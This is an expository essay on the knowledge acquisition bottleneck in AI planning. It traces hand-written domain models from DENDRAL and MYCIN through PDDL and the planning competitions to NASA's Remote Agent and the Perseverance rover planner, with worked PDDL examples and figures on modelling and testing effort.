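# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in AI planning: hand-written domain models and the attempts to automate them

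## Planning domain models and the origin of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action in advance. Given a situation and a goal, a planning program, or planner, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Researchers have applied planners to spacecraft, urban traffic control, machine tool calibration and building operation. Many planners are domain-independent, which means that the same search program handles parcels, satellites or traffic lights, and a separate formal description, called the domain model, contains everything specific to each. The domain model lists the properties and relations that matter in a kind of world and, for every action, the conditions under which an agent can take it and the facts that it changes.

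A planning specialist usually writes the domain model by talking to people who know the domain, encoding what they say, and testing and correcting the result. This work is slow and expensive, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The phrase comes from the expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s, programs that imitated the judgement of experts such as chemists and physicians using rules those experts had supplied. The bottleneck severely limits agents that act by planning, because they cannot act in a world that nobody has yet described to them. Researchers have tried to make programs learn or generate these descriptions for nearly as long as they have recognized the problem.

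### What a planner receives and returns

A domain-independent planner receives a domain model together with a problem instance, which names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. It returns a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, or it reports that it found none. The standard notation for both inputs is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Here is a complete PDDL model of a small world called Delivery, in which one robot carries packages between the cells of a grid:

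```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types cell package)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?c - cell)
    (at ?p - package ?c - cell)
    (adjacent ?c1 ?c2 - cell)
    (holding ?p - package)
    (hand-empty))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - cell)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
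  (:action pick
    :parameters (?p - package ?c - cell)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?c) (at ?p ?c) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding ?p) (not (at ?p ?c)) (not (hand-empty))))
  (:action drop
    :parameters (?p - package ?c - cell)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?c) (holding ?p))
    :effect (and (at ?p ?c) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?p)))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The five predicates are properties or relations that hold or fail to hold of given objects. Each of the three action schemas has parameters, preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what the action makes true or, after the word "not", false). A problem instance on a grid of four cells, a1 and a2 above b1 and b2, looks like this:

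```
(define (problem one-parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects a1 a2 b1 b2 - cell  parcel - package)
  (:init (robot-at a1) (at parcel a1) (hand-empty)
         (adjacent a1 a2) (adjacent a2 a1)
         (adjacent a1 b1) (adjacent b1 a1)
         (adjacent a2 b2) (adjacent b2 a2)
         (adjacent b1 b2) (adjacent b2 b1))
  (:goal (at parcel a2)))
```

A state is the set of facts that are true at a moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. To get a concrete action, the planner puts objects in place of a schema's variables, as in pick(parcel, a1). Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (2025), set out the rule that governs what happens next. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it adds and del(a) for the facts it deletes. The action is applicable in a state s if every member of pre(a) is in s, and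 it then produces the new state

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In words: remove the deleted facts, then put in the added ones. (Their version also allows preconditions that require a fact to be absent, which Delivery does not need.) A plan solves the instance if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. Three actions are enough here:

| Action | Facts removed | Facts added |
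|---|---|---|
| pick(parcel, a1) | at(parcel, a1), hand-empty | holding(parcel) |
| move(a1, a2) | robot-at(a1) | robot-at(a2) |
| drop(parcel, a2) | holding(parcel) | at(parcel, a2), hand-empty |

Suppose the modeller forgot one effect, so that move no longer deletes the robot's old position. The file is still correct PDDL. In a new instance, the robot is in a1, the parcel is in a2, and the goal is to have the parcel in a1. The real robot needs four actions to go to a2, pick up the parcel, come back and put it down. With the faulty model, a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns three: move(a1, a2), pick(parcel, a2), drop(parcel, a1). After the move, the state contains both robot-at(a1) and robot-at(a2), so the preconditions for dropping the parcel in a1 hold. The search made no error and the plan is valid for the model, but the real robot is still in a2 with the parcel in its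 gripper and can't carry out the third action.

The same omission may go unnoticed on the original instance. The working plan of pick, move and drop is still a shortest plan there, but so is move(a1, a2), pick(parcel, a1), drop(parcel, a2), which fails at its second action. Which plan the planner returns depends on how it breaks ties, so a modeller who tests only this instance may well see the working plan and conclude that the model is right.

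Omissions can also make a planner report that a solvable problem has no solution. If drop did not restore hand-empty, for example, the robot could pick up only one package, so the planner would find no plan for carrying two. Bercher and colleagues write that a wrong model can produce plans that do not work or prevent the planner from finding ones that do, and that in the extreme case it makes the system unsafe.

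Delivery is a lifted model because its predicates and schemas contain variables. A propositional model has no variables. Each of its facts is an indivisible symbol, such as parcel-at-a1, that is either true or false, and each of its actions applies to fixed objects. On a ten-by-ten grid with 20 packages, the single predicate "at" becomes 2,000 facts, pick and drop become 2,000 actions each, and move becomes 360. The main drawback for knowledge acquisition is that a propositional model cannot be reused when the objects change. A propositional model of a four-cell grid contains nothing about a fifth cell, so whoever wrote or learned it has to start again, whereas the lifted model above works for any grid and any number of packages. Size is a lesser problem, since most planners expand a lifted model into a propositional one for their own use, as Edelkamp and Mehler noted of the planners of their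 day in *Knowledge Acquisition and Knowledge Engineering in the ModPlan Workbench* (2005).

The learning literature also uses the term trace, which means a recorded sequence of actions, with or without the states between them. A log of the robot carrying out the three-step plan is a trace. A trace without states is easy to collect, but it may not show which model is correct. The sequence pick, move, drop is possible under both the correct model and the one with the missing effect, so a learner can't use it to choose between them. If the trace includes the states, the learner can tell the two models apart because robot-at(a1) is absent after the move. Edelkamp and Mehler called it "practically infeasible" to learn a PDDL model from traces without any knowledge from an expert, and in their own tool a person confirmed preconditions and effects in choice boxes. LOCM, a system from the end of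 the same decade, showed that this view was too pessimistic for many domains.

### DENDRAL, MYCIN and the word "bottleneck"

The separation of a general program from its body of knowledge took shape outside planning, at Stanford University in the second half of the 1960s. The DENDRAL project, begun in 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the pieces produced by bombarding a compound with electrons. At first the chemistry was written into the program code. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, recall that the atomic weight of carbon was part of a function called WEIGHT, which a programmer had to change whenever a new element came up. The group then moved such facts into tables where the program could look them up.

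Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, a Stanford memo, report that once part of the theory was in a table, they could revise it many times in a session of an hour or two at the console. Most of the time now went to the chemist's deliberation about what the rules should be. They called eliciting and programming new pieces of mass spectrometry theory "one of the greatest bottlenecks in our total system", because information passed from expert to program more slowly than they would have liked and the theory was less well defined than they had hoped. It was a collection of principles and empirical generalisations, with ad hoc rules for the exceptions.

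The memo's best evidence is a condensed dialogue between a chemist and a programmer about ketones, a common class of organic compounds. The chemist says that three processes dominate their spectra. The programmer asks whether one of these, the loss of carbon monoxide, happens in every case, and the chemist says yes, it is that simple. The programmer codes the rules expecting to get them wrong, since the chemist will find it easier to correct specific errors than to explain everything at once. At the second session the chemist sees from the program's output that it handles one of the processes wrongly, and adds two points that had not come to mind the first time. They then spend much of the time tracing errors to a misunderstanding by the programmer. Both were competent and willing, but the chemist could recognise a missing rule in a wrong answer far more readily than recite it in advance.

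The word "bottleneck" goes back at least to the autumn of 1969. Buchanan and Shortliffe credit a 1970 publication by the same group, and earlier uses may exist. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, made the more famous statement in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), where he called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building intelligent agents for practical use. Knowledge acquisition had been one of several difficulties in a chemistry project, but it now mattered more because Feigenbaum held that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He wrote that agents "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." If so, the rate at which people can supply knowledge limits what such programs can do.

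DENDRAL gave mixed support to Feigenbaum's claim that a program's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its method. With instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which the chemists had given it their specialist rules, which fits the claim well. In one difficult case, its knowledge of mass spectrometry would have left over 1.25 million candidate structures, and a simple theory of a second instrument's readings cut these to the one correct structure. But that case added new data along with new knowledge, so it does not isolate the contribution of either. Feigenbaum's own results also show that method mattered more in DENDRAL than the claim allows. When the task was to enumerate the structures that satisfy given constraints, without instrument data, no human could match DENDRAL's generator, which rested on a combinatorial algorithm proven to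 be complete.

The paper also reports how much time knowledge acquisition took. PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, stored its knowledge in 55 if-then rules. Engineers obtained these from one expert physiologist, using 100 selected cases. The program's diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of 150 further cases, depending on the disease and on how strictly agreement was defined. The work took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. Per rule, that is under an hour of the physiologist's time and a little under two working days of engineering.

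Feigenbaum presented these numbers as a pleasant surprise, and they are probably close to the best case. The team had a decade of practice, the subject was narrow, and the engineers didn't have to write an inference program. They reused the one from MYCIN, the group's system for diagnosing blood infections and meningitis, after removing the rules about infections. Even so, most of the work was engineering. Assuming a 40-hour week, the upper limit of 20 person-weeks for engineering is 16 times the upper limit on the expert's hours.

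MYCIN itself had been harder to build. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe a six-step loop that its builders repeated many times. The expert proposes a rule, the engineer adds it and then reruns old cases to check that nothing has broken, the two discuss any damage, and the expert tries new cases until something goes wrong. They then return to the first step, unless a substantial number of cases has passed without trouble. The builders considered the time this took one of the key problems in making an expert system. They had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it, but experts sometimes had to know how a new rule would affect the solution as a whole. A support program called TEIRESIAS led the expert back through a faulty chain of reasoning to the rule at fault. Its makers considered it a great success as an experiment, although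 the collaborating physicians never used all of it routinely.

Feigenbaum made his remark about the bottleneck while describing META-DENDRAL, an attempt to get round it. The program took mass spectra of molecules with known structures and searched for fragmentation rules that would explain them. In some tests it recreated rules that the team had earlier obtained from chemists. For one family of complex molecules, it found rule sets that no chemist had fully worked out, and a chemistry journal published them. But people still had to supply the spectra, the structures and, most importantly, the language of atoms, bonds and breaks in which the program expressed its rules.

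### The complaint reaches planning

Planning had its own version of the division. STRIPS, the planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, gave the field its simple language of preconditions, added facts and deleted facts, and this is the core of the Delivery model. The knowledge in such a model differs in kind from what PUFF contained. A PUFF rule records a physiologist's judgement of what a set of readings suggests. A move schema records what happens when a robot moves, which nobody needs an apprenticeship to know. Private expertise was the difficulty with DENDRAL's chemist. In a planning model much of the trouble lies in stating everything, including facts so obvious that no one thinks to mention them, such as that a robot which has gone to a2 is no longer in a1. (Real applications add the other trouble too. Few planning specialists know how to calibrate a machine tool.)

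PDDL appeared in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. In their 2017 tutorial *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, Chrpa and Vallati trace its first version to STRIPS, with several extensions. The competitions used this common language to run many planners on identical inputs. The organisers supplied domain models and problem instances, and entrants supplied planners. In the 2014 Agile track, a planner scored 0 for an instance it failed to solve and 1/(1 + log₁₀(T/T*)) for one it solved, where T is its running time and T* the fastest time of any entrant. A planner ten times slower than the fastest scored half a point. The score did not depend on who wrote the domain model, how long that took, or whether it described a real domain correctly.

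People who worked on modelling soon objected. McCluskey (2000), in *Knowledge Engineering for Planning ROADMAP*, a working paper from the University of Leeds, defined a separate subject covering the acquisition, validation and maintenance of domain models, along with the choice and tuning of planners to run on them. In 2003 PLANET, a European research network on planning, published its own roadmap, *Technological roadmap on AI planning and scheduling* (Biundo, Aylett and colleagues, 2003), with McCluskey among the editors. It included the subject, defined in much the same way. A competition for knowledge engineering followed in 2005. ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, justified the competition in its announcement by saying that a flawed domain model produces a flawed application, however powerful the planner.

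The series changed format nearly every time, according to the tutorial. In 2005 entrants brought modelling tools, and in 2009 they brought programs that translate an application's own language into a planner's. In 2007 and 2012, teams worked on tasks handed out before the conference, and in 2016 they had to model unfamiliar scenarios on the spot within a fixed time. The *Preface to special issue on knowledge engineering for planning and scheduling*, which introduces papers from the 2009 contest, says that some saw the need to handcraft models as "a limiting factor" in putting planning to use.

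The format of the planning competitions may have turned research away from modelling. Chrpa and Vallati come close to saying so. They write that the competitions advanced work on planners, while methods and tools for developing models "have had relatively little attention". Edelkamp and Mehler, who entered the 2005 knowledge engineering contest, had also credited the competitions with faster planners, but observed that industry still made little use of them. These accounts come from people who build modelling tools, and they show only that the competitions and the neglect of modelling coincided. Counting papers on planners and papers on modelling, before and after 1998, would better test whether one caused the other.

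There is also some evidence that the planning competitions were not the only reason modelling received less attention. Chrpa and Vallati list the low number of entries, compared with the planning competitions, among the disappointments of the 2016 modelling contest, the fifth in its series. They also say that the field still lacked "an agreed and usable notion" of what makes a model good. Running time can be measured with a clock, but model quality had to be assessed by a panel of judges, who in 2016 looked at correctness, readability, generality and originality. It seems likely that researchers worked where progress was easy to measure, and that the planning competitions strengthened a bias that would have existed without them. The competitions also helped toolmakers by giving them a single language to target.

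### Tools, effort and the order of the lines

The tools had limited success. GIPO let a modeller describe a domain in terms of kinds of objects and then checked the description for consistency. itSIMPLE started from diagrams in UML, a notation that software engineers already used. Chrpa and Vallati summarise a comparison in which a PDDL expert with a plain text editor, a user of itSIMPLE and a PDDL expert with GIPO modelled three real domains: road accident management, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control. One criterion was how quickly each method produced an acceptable model, but the summary gives no hours to compare with PUFF's 20 person-weeks. Chrpa and Vallati report that each method required special expertise. The tools offered no support for teamwork and little help with debugging, most covered only part of PDDL, and some could not handle models edited elsewhere. In the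 2016 contest most teams used no modelling tools.

In one of the 2016 scenarios, a hero walks through a dungeon and dies on entering a monster's room without a sword, or on trying to leave a room while its trap is still armed. The competitors replaced the move action with two, one for a hero with a sword, who may enter only rooms without traps, and one for a hero without a sword, who may enter only rooms without monsters. The hero cannot die in these models, which helps planners because they never reach a dead end. But the models now describe sensible play rather than the rules of the game, and Chrpa and Vallati ask how easily anyone could change them if those rules changed. An expert's model of a domain may thus contain much unstated advice to the planner.

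Even the order of the lines can act as advice. The mathematical definition of a domain model uses sets, in which order means nothing, but a PDDL file has to list its contents somehow. Adele Howe and Eric Dahlman noticed in 2002 that shuffling actions and preconditions could alter a planner's performance. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, studied the effect on a much larger scale. For a model with predicates P and action schemas A, the number of possible orderings is

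|P|! · |A|! · ∏ (|pre(a)|! · |eff(a)|!),

where the product runs over the schemas and eff(a) contains the added and the deleted facts together. The little Delivery model can be written in 1,244,160 ways that all mean the same.

The experiment reran the Agile track of the 2014 competition with 12 planners on 13 of its domains, using 50 random orderings of each model. A planner called Probe solved 104 instances with its best orderings and 67 with its worst. It ranked eighth on its median scores, but could have come second if it had good orderings and some of its rivals had poor ones, or eleventh if the reverse were true. The winner, Cedalion, solved 144 or 145 instances whatever the order, perhaps because its underlying software sorts the actions alphabetically before the search begins. Vallati and colleagues suggest that ties are the likely cause of the other planners' sensitivity, since many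 planners take whichever option comes first or last when several look equally good. A tie likewise decided which of two plans came out of the faulty Delivery model. When they used a program to search for good orderings, planners ran up to 25 times faster.

These results show that competition rankings below first place depend partly on how someone happened to order the contents of a file. They also add to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a correct and complete model may still make a given planner slow, and the fastest ordering differs from planner to planner. Even thorough knowledge of the domain gives a modeller no way to guess which ordering will be fastest.

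More recently, Alnazer and Georgievski (2023) wrote in *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* that engineers still usually design planning knowledge ad hoc, and that the quality of the model depends mainly on their ability and tools. They also found no support for the earlier step of working out which features of a real domain the model must capture. They drew a classification of such features from 20 studies and illustrated it with building management. The classification may serve as a checklist, but engineers must still write the model themselves.

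In 2025 Bercher and colleagues still called model creation "a tedious and error-prone task – even for planning experts". The tools they list are mostly editors, including the website planning.domains and an extension for Visual Studio Code, with syntax highlighting, automatic completion and some visualisation. They judge these tools extremely useful, but limited when it comes to developing or repairing a model automatically. Their survey adopts a four-level scale, in which an initial model is not yet syntactically correct, a compilable model is syntactically correct but lacks the full dynamics of the domain, a runnable model solves at least some problems, and a proven model meets the requirements of its application. The Delivery model with the missing effect is runnable, so its error is easy to miss, because an editor that checks syntax reports no problem and a planner returns plans.

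The survey discusses the same fault, with a truck in place of the robot. A modeller might want to require that no truck is ever in two places at once and have a program change the model to ensure this. Programs can already work out from a finished model which facts exclude each other, but Bercher and colleagues knew of none that could repair a model to satisfy such a requirement.

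## NASA's Remote Agent: a hand-written model on a spacecraft

NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in October 1998 to test new technologies, left one of the fullest records of what it takes to write a planning model and then rely on it. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent controlled the probe for parts of one week. Flight controllers usually send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but Remote Agent instead received goals and worked out the commands on board. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's own report, lists only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the probe's position, and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

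### Three programs and their models

Remote Agent combined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis engine. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. To determine the probe's position, for instance, it had to schedule photographs of certain asteroids, with the camera on and the probe pointed at each one, and add a turn whenever the probe was facing another way. The executive carried out the schedule by breaking each task into commands and monitoring whether the commanded states held. The diagnosis engine, Livingstone, predicted what the sensors should read after each command. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely set of component faults to explain the difference, and then for the least demanding repair. When no repair worked, the executive put the probe into a standby state and requested a new plan.

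All three programs worked from descriptions written by people. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) explains the one the planner used. A STRIPS plan is a sequence of actions without durations, but a spacecraft does several things at once and each takes time, so the planner's model used timelines. A timeline is the history of one changing feature of the spacecraft, such as its attitude (the direction it points). The planner fills each timeline with tokens, which are stretches of time in which one activity or state holds, such as turning towards an asteroid or pointing steadily at it. Constraints determine what must come before a token, after it or at the same time.

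Thrusting with the ion engine, for example, required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after. The probe had to point steadily in the right direction throughout, and thrusting used 2,416 watts of the available power. A turn had to begin when steady pointing at the old target ended and finish when steady pointing at the new one began. The planner got the turn's duration from the probe's attitude control software during the search, rather than from the model.

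| Part of the planner's model | Timelines | Constraints | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 3 | 14 | Whether the camera works, whether it is on, picture taking |
| Ion engine | 4 | 12 | Start-up, standby, thrusting, total thrust so far |
| Attitude | 2 | 4 | Turns and steady pointing, with the solar panels facing the Sun |
| Power | 2 | 1 | Peak use against the power available |
| Navigation and Remote Agent's own operation | 7 | 17 | Position fixes, time set aside for planning, scripted commands |

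The whole model thus had 18 timelines and 48 constraints. It covered only the parts of the probe needed for cruising between targets.

Livingstone's model listed the modes that each component could be in, such as on, off or stuck for a switch. Most components also had an "unknown" mode, which was compatible with any behaviour, so Livingstone could detect that a part had failed in a way no engineer had described, but not what the failure was. For the executive, engineers wrote procedures that broke tasks down into commands. Several groups therefore each wrote their own description of the ion engine, and anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent handled it had to talk to three people. Bernard and colleagues suggested organising future teams by spacecraft subsystem.

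Another mission could use the three programs unchanged, but it would need new models. To adapt the planner, engineers would have to find and encode all the rules for operating the new spacecraft, then design search advice so that the planner could find a plan in the time allowed. This advice was essential on Deep Space 1, where the planner shared a slow processor with the flight software and took 50 to 90 minutes per plan.

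Jónsson and colleagues wanted to keep the search advice separate from the description of the spacecraft, but found this difficult. Some logically correct models forced the planner into long searches to establish simple facts, so the engineers added variables to rule out unpromising options. They also added a timeline that kept a running total of thrust, because the search advice could refer only to the token in question. These additions made the model fragile. The engineers had developed it around one fixed scenario, and when the scenario changed, the planner often failed to finish in time. The models of the 2016 dungeon contest mixed description and advice in the same way.

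### What the work cost

Remote Agent cost $8 million in three phases. A prototype cost $500,000 between May and November 1995. The next phase, up to March 1997, cost $4.5 million, while Remote Agent was still meant to be part of the probe's regular flight software. The project then reduced it to an experiment of at most six days, which cost another $3 million up to June 1999. The total includes designing the three programs and fitting them into 32 megabytes of memory on the flight computer. Bernard and colleagues divide the later effort into development, testing, integration and management, so the cost of the models alone is unknown.

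Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, mostly for faults but sometimes to request a change. Of these, 233 were about the planner, 100 about the executive and 85 about Livingstone. About 45% of the planner reports, or roughly 105, concerned the planner's model, which is about two for every constraint in the table above. Fewer than 10% concerned its search program, and the last of those was filed in September 1998. Most of the other planner reports were about matters such as the format of the files that the programs exchanged.

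A second count attributes a larger share of the defects to the search program, or planning engine. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, sorted 193 defects by type and assigned 57 of them, or 30%, to the engine. In 84 cases the planner had produced a wrong plan or failed to produce one in time. If most of those faults lay in the model, its share was again about 44%. Defects were probably divided between engine and interface differently in the two counts. The model was the largest single source of defects in both, but the engine may have needed more correction than the lower figure suggests.

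### Problems that appeared late

The team tested the planner extensively in 1998, yet new problems kept appearing in the last months before the flight. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that in most of these cases the planner was operating correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit. Its search was "thrashing", meaning it kept trying and abandoning options without getting nearer to a complete plan.

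One cause was that the testers had assumed a turn took at most 20 minutes, when some real turns could take over an hour, so they tested too narrow a range of lengths. The model's rule about turns was correct, and in flight the attitude control software would have supplied the correct length.

Another cause was a change of scenario. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 decided that Remote Agent should run the ion engine for only about 12 hours and should not switch off the camera, because they were worried about the camera's temperature. The team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The kinds of goals stayed the same, but the spare time between activities disappeared. In the longer scenario, the planner could usually fit the next task in without disturbing the earlier ones. In the shorter one, it had to go back and change earlier choices, and it did this crudely, undoing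 the most recent choice first even if a much earlier one had caused the trouble.

Some failures also occurred only with particular combinations of values. In one, the planner had trouble only when three quantities took certain values together: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for photographs, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The automatic test generator made sure that every pair of chosen values occurred in some test, but not every combination of three.

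The missing effect made the Delivery model inaccurate, and anyone could have found the error by comparing the model with a real robot. These late failures were harder to find because the planner could fail to produce a plan in time even when every part of the model was accurate.

### The cost of trusting the model

To test the planner, Smith and colleagues reduced its inputs to 20 parameters, such as the starting time and the state of the camera switch, and chose a few values for each. They report that a typical round of testing had 289 cases and took about six working weeks. Running the cases and the programs that checked the results took a tenth of a week. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three weeks, mostly because the model or the interfaces had changed since the last round. Reviewing the results took another week and a half, because the checking programs could detect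 failures but not their causes.

The tests also required people to supply much of the knowledge a second time. Checking a plan only against the model that had produced it would have missed any error in the model, so the team wrote a separate set of requirements in logic and had spacecraft engineers check the English versions. The requirements could still be incomplete or mistranslated. The team also knew of no established way to measure how much of a planning model a set of tests had covered, and they chose many test values by intuition.

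The problem was worst for replanning. After a serious fault, the executive could request a new plan at any point in the two-day scenario. Counted in seconds, that made 172,800 possible starting times, each giving the planner a slightly different problem. Team members who knew the model well worked out by hand the 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, then tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more faults. The team estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times, or some 14 minutes of the two days, and prepared a procedure in case that happened. They tested only about one starting time in 2,000, but choosing those times required people who understood the model well enough to predict where it would behave differently.

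As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to correct faults. From January 1999 a board of senior members had to approve every change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Any correction might have unexpected effects elsewhere, because parts of the model sometimes rested on conflicting, unstated assumptions. The team also no longer had time to repeat all the tests. It sometimes left a known fault in the model and adopted a flight rule that kept the spacecraft out of the situation where the fault mattered.

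Formal testing of all of Remote Agent took about one person-year, with four engineers working half-time for six months. That is more than twice the upper limit on the engineering time for PUFF, the lung disease program, and it doesn't include the many faults that developers found while putting the system together. Bernard and colleagues don't say how long the models took to write, so the time spent on writing and testing can't be compared. But their account suggests that writing a constraint was often the easy part, and that each later change required another round of checking.

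### The flight

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. The planner's first search differed from the one in rehearsal, which worried the team until they traced the difference to a file of target asteroids that did not match the copy on the ground. The plan was still correct. Remote Agent then handled a simulated fault in the camera switch by making a new plan. Early the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop.

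The cause was a missing safeguard in the executive's code, not an error in the model. Without the safeguard, two processes running in parallel could interfere with each other. Each ended up waiting for a signal from the other, so the executive stopped carrying out the plan. The fault depended on exact timing and had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. Because the testers had concentrated on the models, they had tested the underlying programs mainly as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues concluded that such programs need mathematical verification, which would be expensive but would benefit every later mission that used the programs.

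By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives. Overnight, in about ten hours, the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the rest. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new scenario but rejected a fix to the executive's code because it had not been tested enough. The scenario ran on 21 May. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the probe's ordinary software and Remote Agent, but this did no harm, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. Jónsson and colleagues point out that preparing and approving a new sequence of complex activities for a spacecraft usually takes several days, whereas the planner made it possible to develop a new scenario in less than an hour. The team could change the goals without changing the model, which is the main benefit of writing one.

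The team also concluded that its high-level models had needed little tuning. Engineers had built the first versions before April 1997, and the models for the executive and Livingstone then stayed the same for a year and a half, probably because they were abstract. A model that contains only the rule that the ion engine must be in standby before it thrusts remains true when engineers learn more about how the engine works.

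The conclusion is too generous when applied to the planner. Smith and colleagues counted 30 changes to the parameters of its tokens, although Bernard and colleagues write that its model changed only to make the search more efficient. The testers had to check the results whether a change corrected a fact or only sped up the search. The description of the spacecraft seems to have been fairly stable, and much of the later work went into making the planner find plans with it and showing that it would do so in flight.

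The team thought that it still faced the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 1997, Smith, Rajan and Muscettola wrote in *Knowledge acquisition for the onboard planner of an autonomous spacecraft* that methods and tools for acquiring and validating planning knowledge were still lacking. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues reported that coding the models had taken substantial knowledge acquisition, and recommended tools that would let spacecraft experts write models directly. Even stating the goals was "a black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform.

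### Planners on spacecraft and rovers since 1999

Few missions carried planners soon after Deep Space 1. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists three later satellites that did. One of them, Earth Observing One, used its planner operationally for over 12 years. In a 2024 overview of such projects, JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the Mars rovers, still described planning software as rarer in flight than on the ground.

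The most important current example is the planner on the Perseverance rover. JPL began developing it in 2016 and has used it for regular operations since October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. Previously, operators on Earth fixed the time of each activity and added a generous margin, which left the rover idle when an activity finished early. The onboard planner can move later activities forward or let the rover sleep to save energy.

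People still write down what a planner needs to know. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes what operators and their tools specify for each of the Perseverance rover's activities, including when it may start, which other activities it depends on, which mechanisms must be warm, and which resources it cannot share. Formulas predict how long the activity will take and how much energy and data it will use. Much of this knowledge is stored in an Activity Dictionary, which supports planning on the ground and supplies information to the planner on the rover. Many operating rules were still outside the software when Perseverance landed in 2021. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 of some 800 flight rules had automatic checks and the rest of the checking was largely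 manual.

The planner also does a narrower job than Remote Agent's did. Operators choose the activities, and the planner schedules them, along with heating for the mechanisms and the rover's sleep. Once it has placed an activity, it never goes back to try a different arrangement. It may miss a schedule that a fuller search would find, but it can't waste time repeatedly undoing and redoing its choices, and its designers could prove that it always stops. They kept its estimated running time below 30 seconds.

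Testing has changed more than modelling. Reich and Chien report 182 test cases and 59 problem reports from testing, with six anomalies in flight by early 2025. Their team had a great advantage over Remote Agent's because the rover had already worked on Mars for about 500 Martian days under the old system. They converted real plans into tests, which made a planned campaign of randomised testing unnecessary. Over 150 staff also trained before regular use began. Even so, Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust in it was "often harder than the actual development work". At first their software added constraints to every plan that kept activities in a fixed order and let them shift only a little.

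Mission teams still rely on restrictions on use because modelling and testing everything is difficult. Hazelrig and colleagues give the example of a promise not to drive blind at midnight, which makes it much simpler to plan how to heat the rover's wheels and motors. The flight rules served the same purpose in 1999, since forbidding a situation took less work than making sure the planner could handle it.

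In December 2025, Perseverance made two drives along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. NASA's release, *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), explains that Claude used the same images and data as human planners to choose waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, writes that the aim was to reduce the time rover drivers spend mapping routes. This saves work on individual plans, but people still supply the reusable description of the rover's activities, including their heating needs and conflicts, that the onboard planner uses.

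## The argument that agents must discover their own abstractions

Many researchers argue that an agent should work out its own abstractions instead of depending on people for its model. An abstraction is a description that keeps what matters for a task and leaves out the rest. For a planner, the abstractions are the predicates and actions of its domain model. The arguments concern the cost of experts, situations that nobody foresaw, who deserves credit for a program's success, and how well a model fits a particular robot. Papers often don't separate these arguments, even though the arguments support different conclusions. In particular, a reason for a program to learn its model may not be a reason for the model to consist of symbols.

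### The cost of experts

Every new domain needs a new model, and the people who can write one are scarce, expensive and not always willing to help. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) equates the bottleneck with the "excessive cost of human involvement". *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses* (Kambhampati, 2007) says that in many domains the first difficulty is getting a model at any level of completeness, and that this burden makes planners unusable there. *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (Vlaanderen, 1990) observes that once companies began building expert systems to replace their experts, at least in part, they could no longer expect the experts to cooperate.

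The argument is weaker for expensive projects. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, accept that a detailed model is necessary and feasible for NASA missions and factory floors. Someone must also collect the data for a learned model and check the result. Learning Remote Agent's model would not have removed the weeks of testing, and the reviewers might also have had to work out what its predicates meant.

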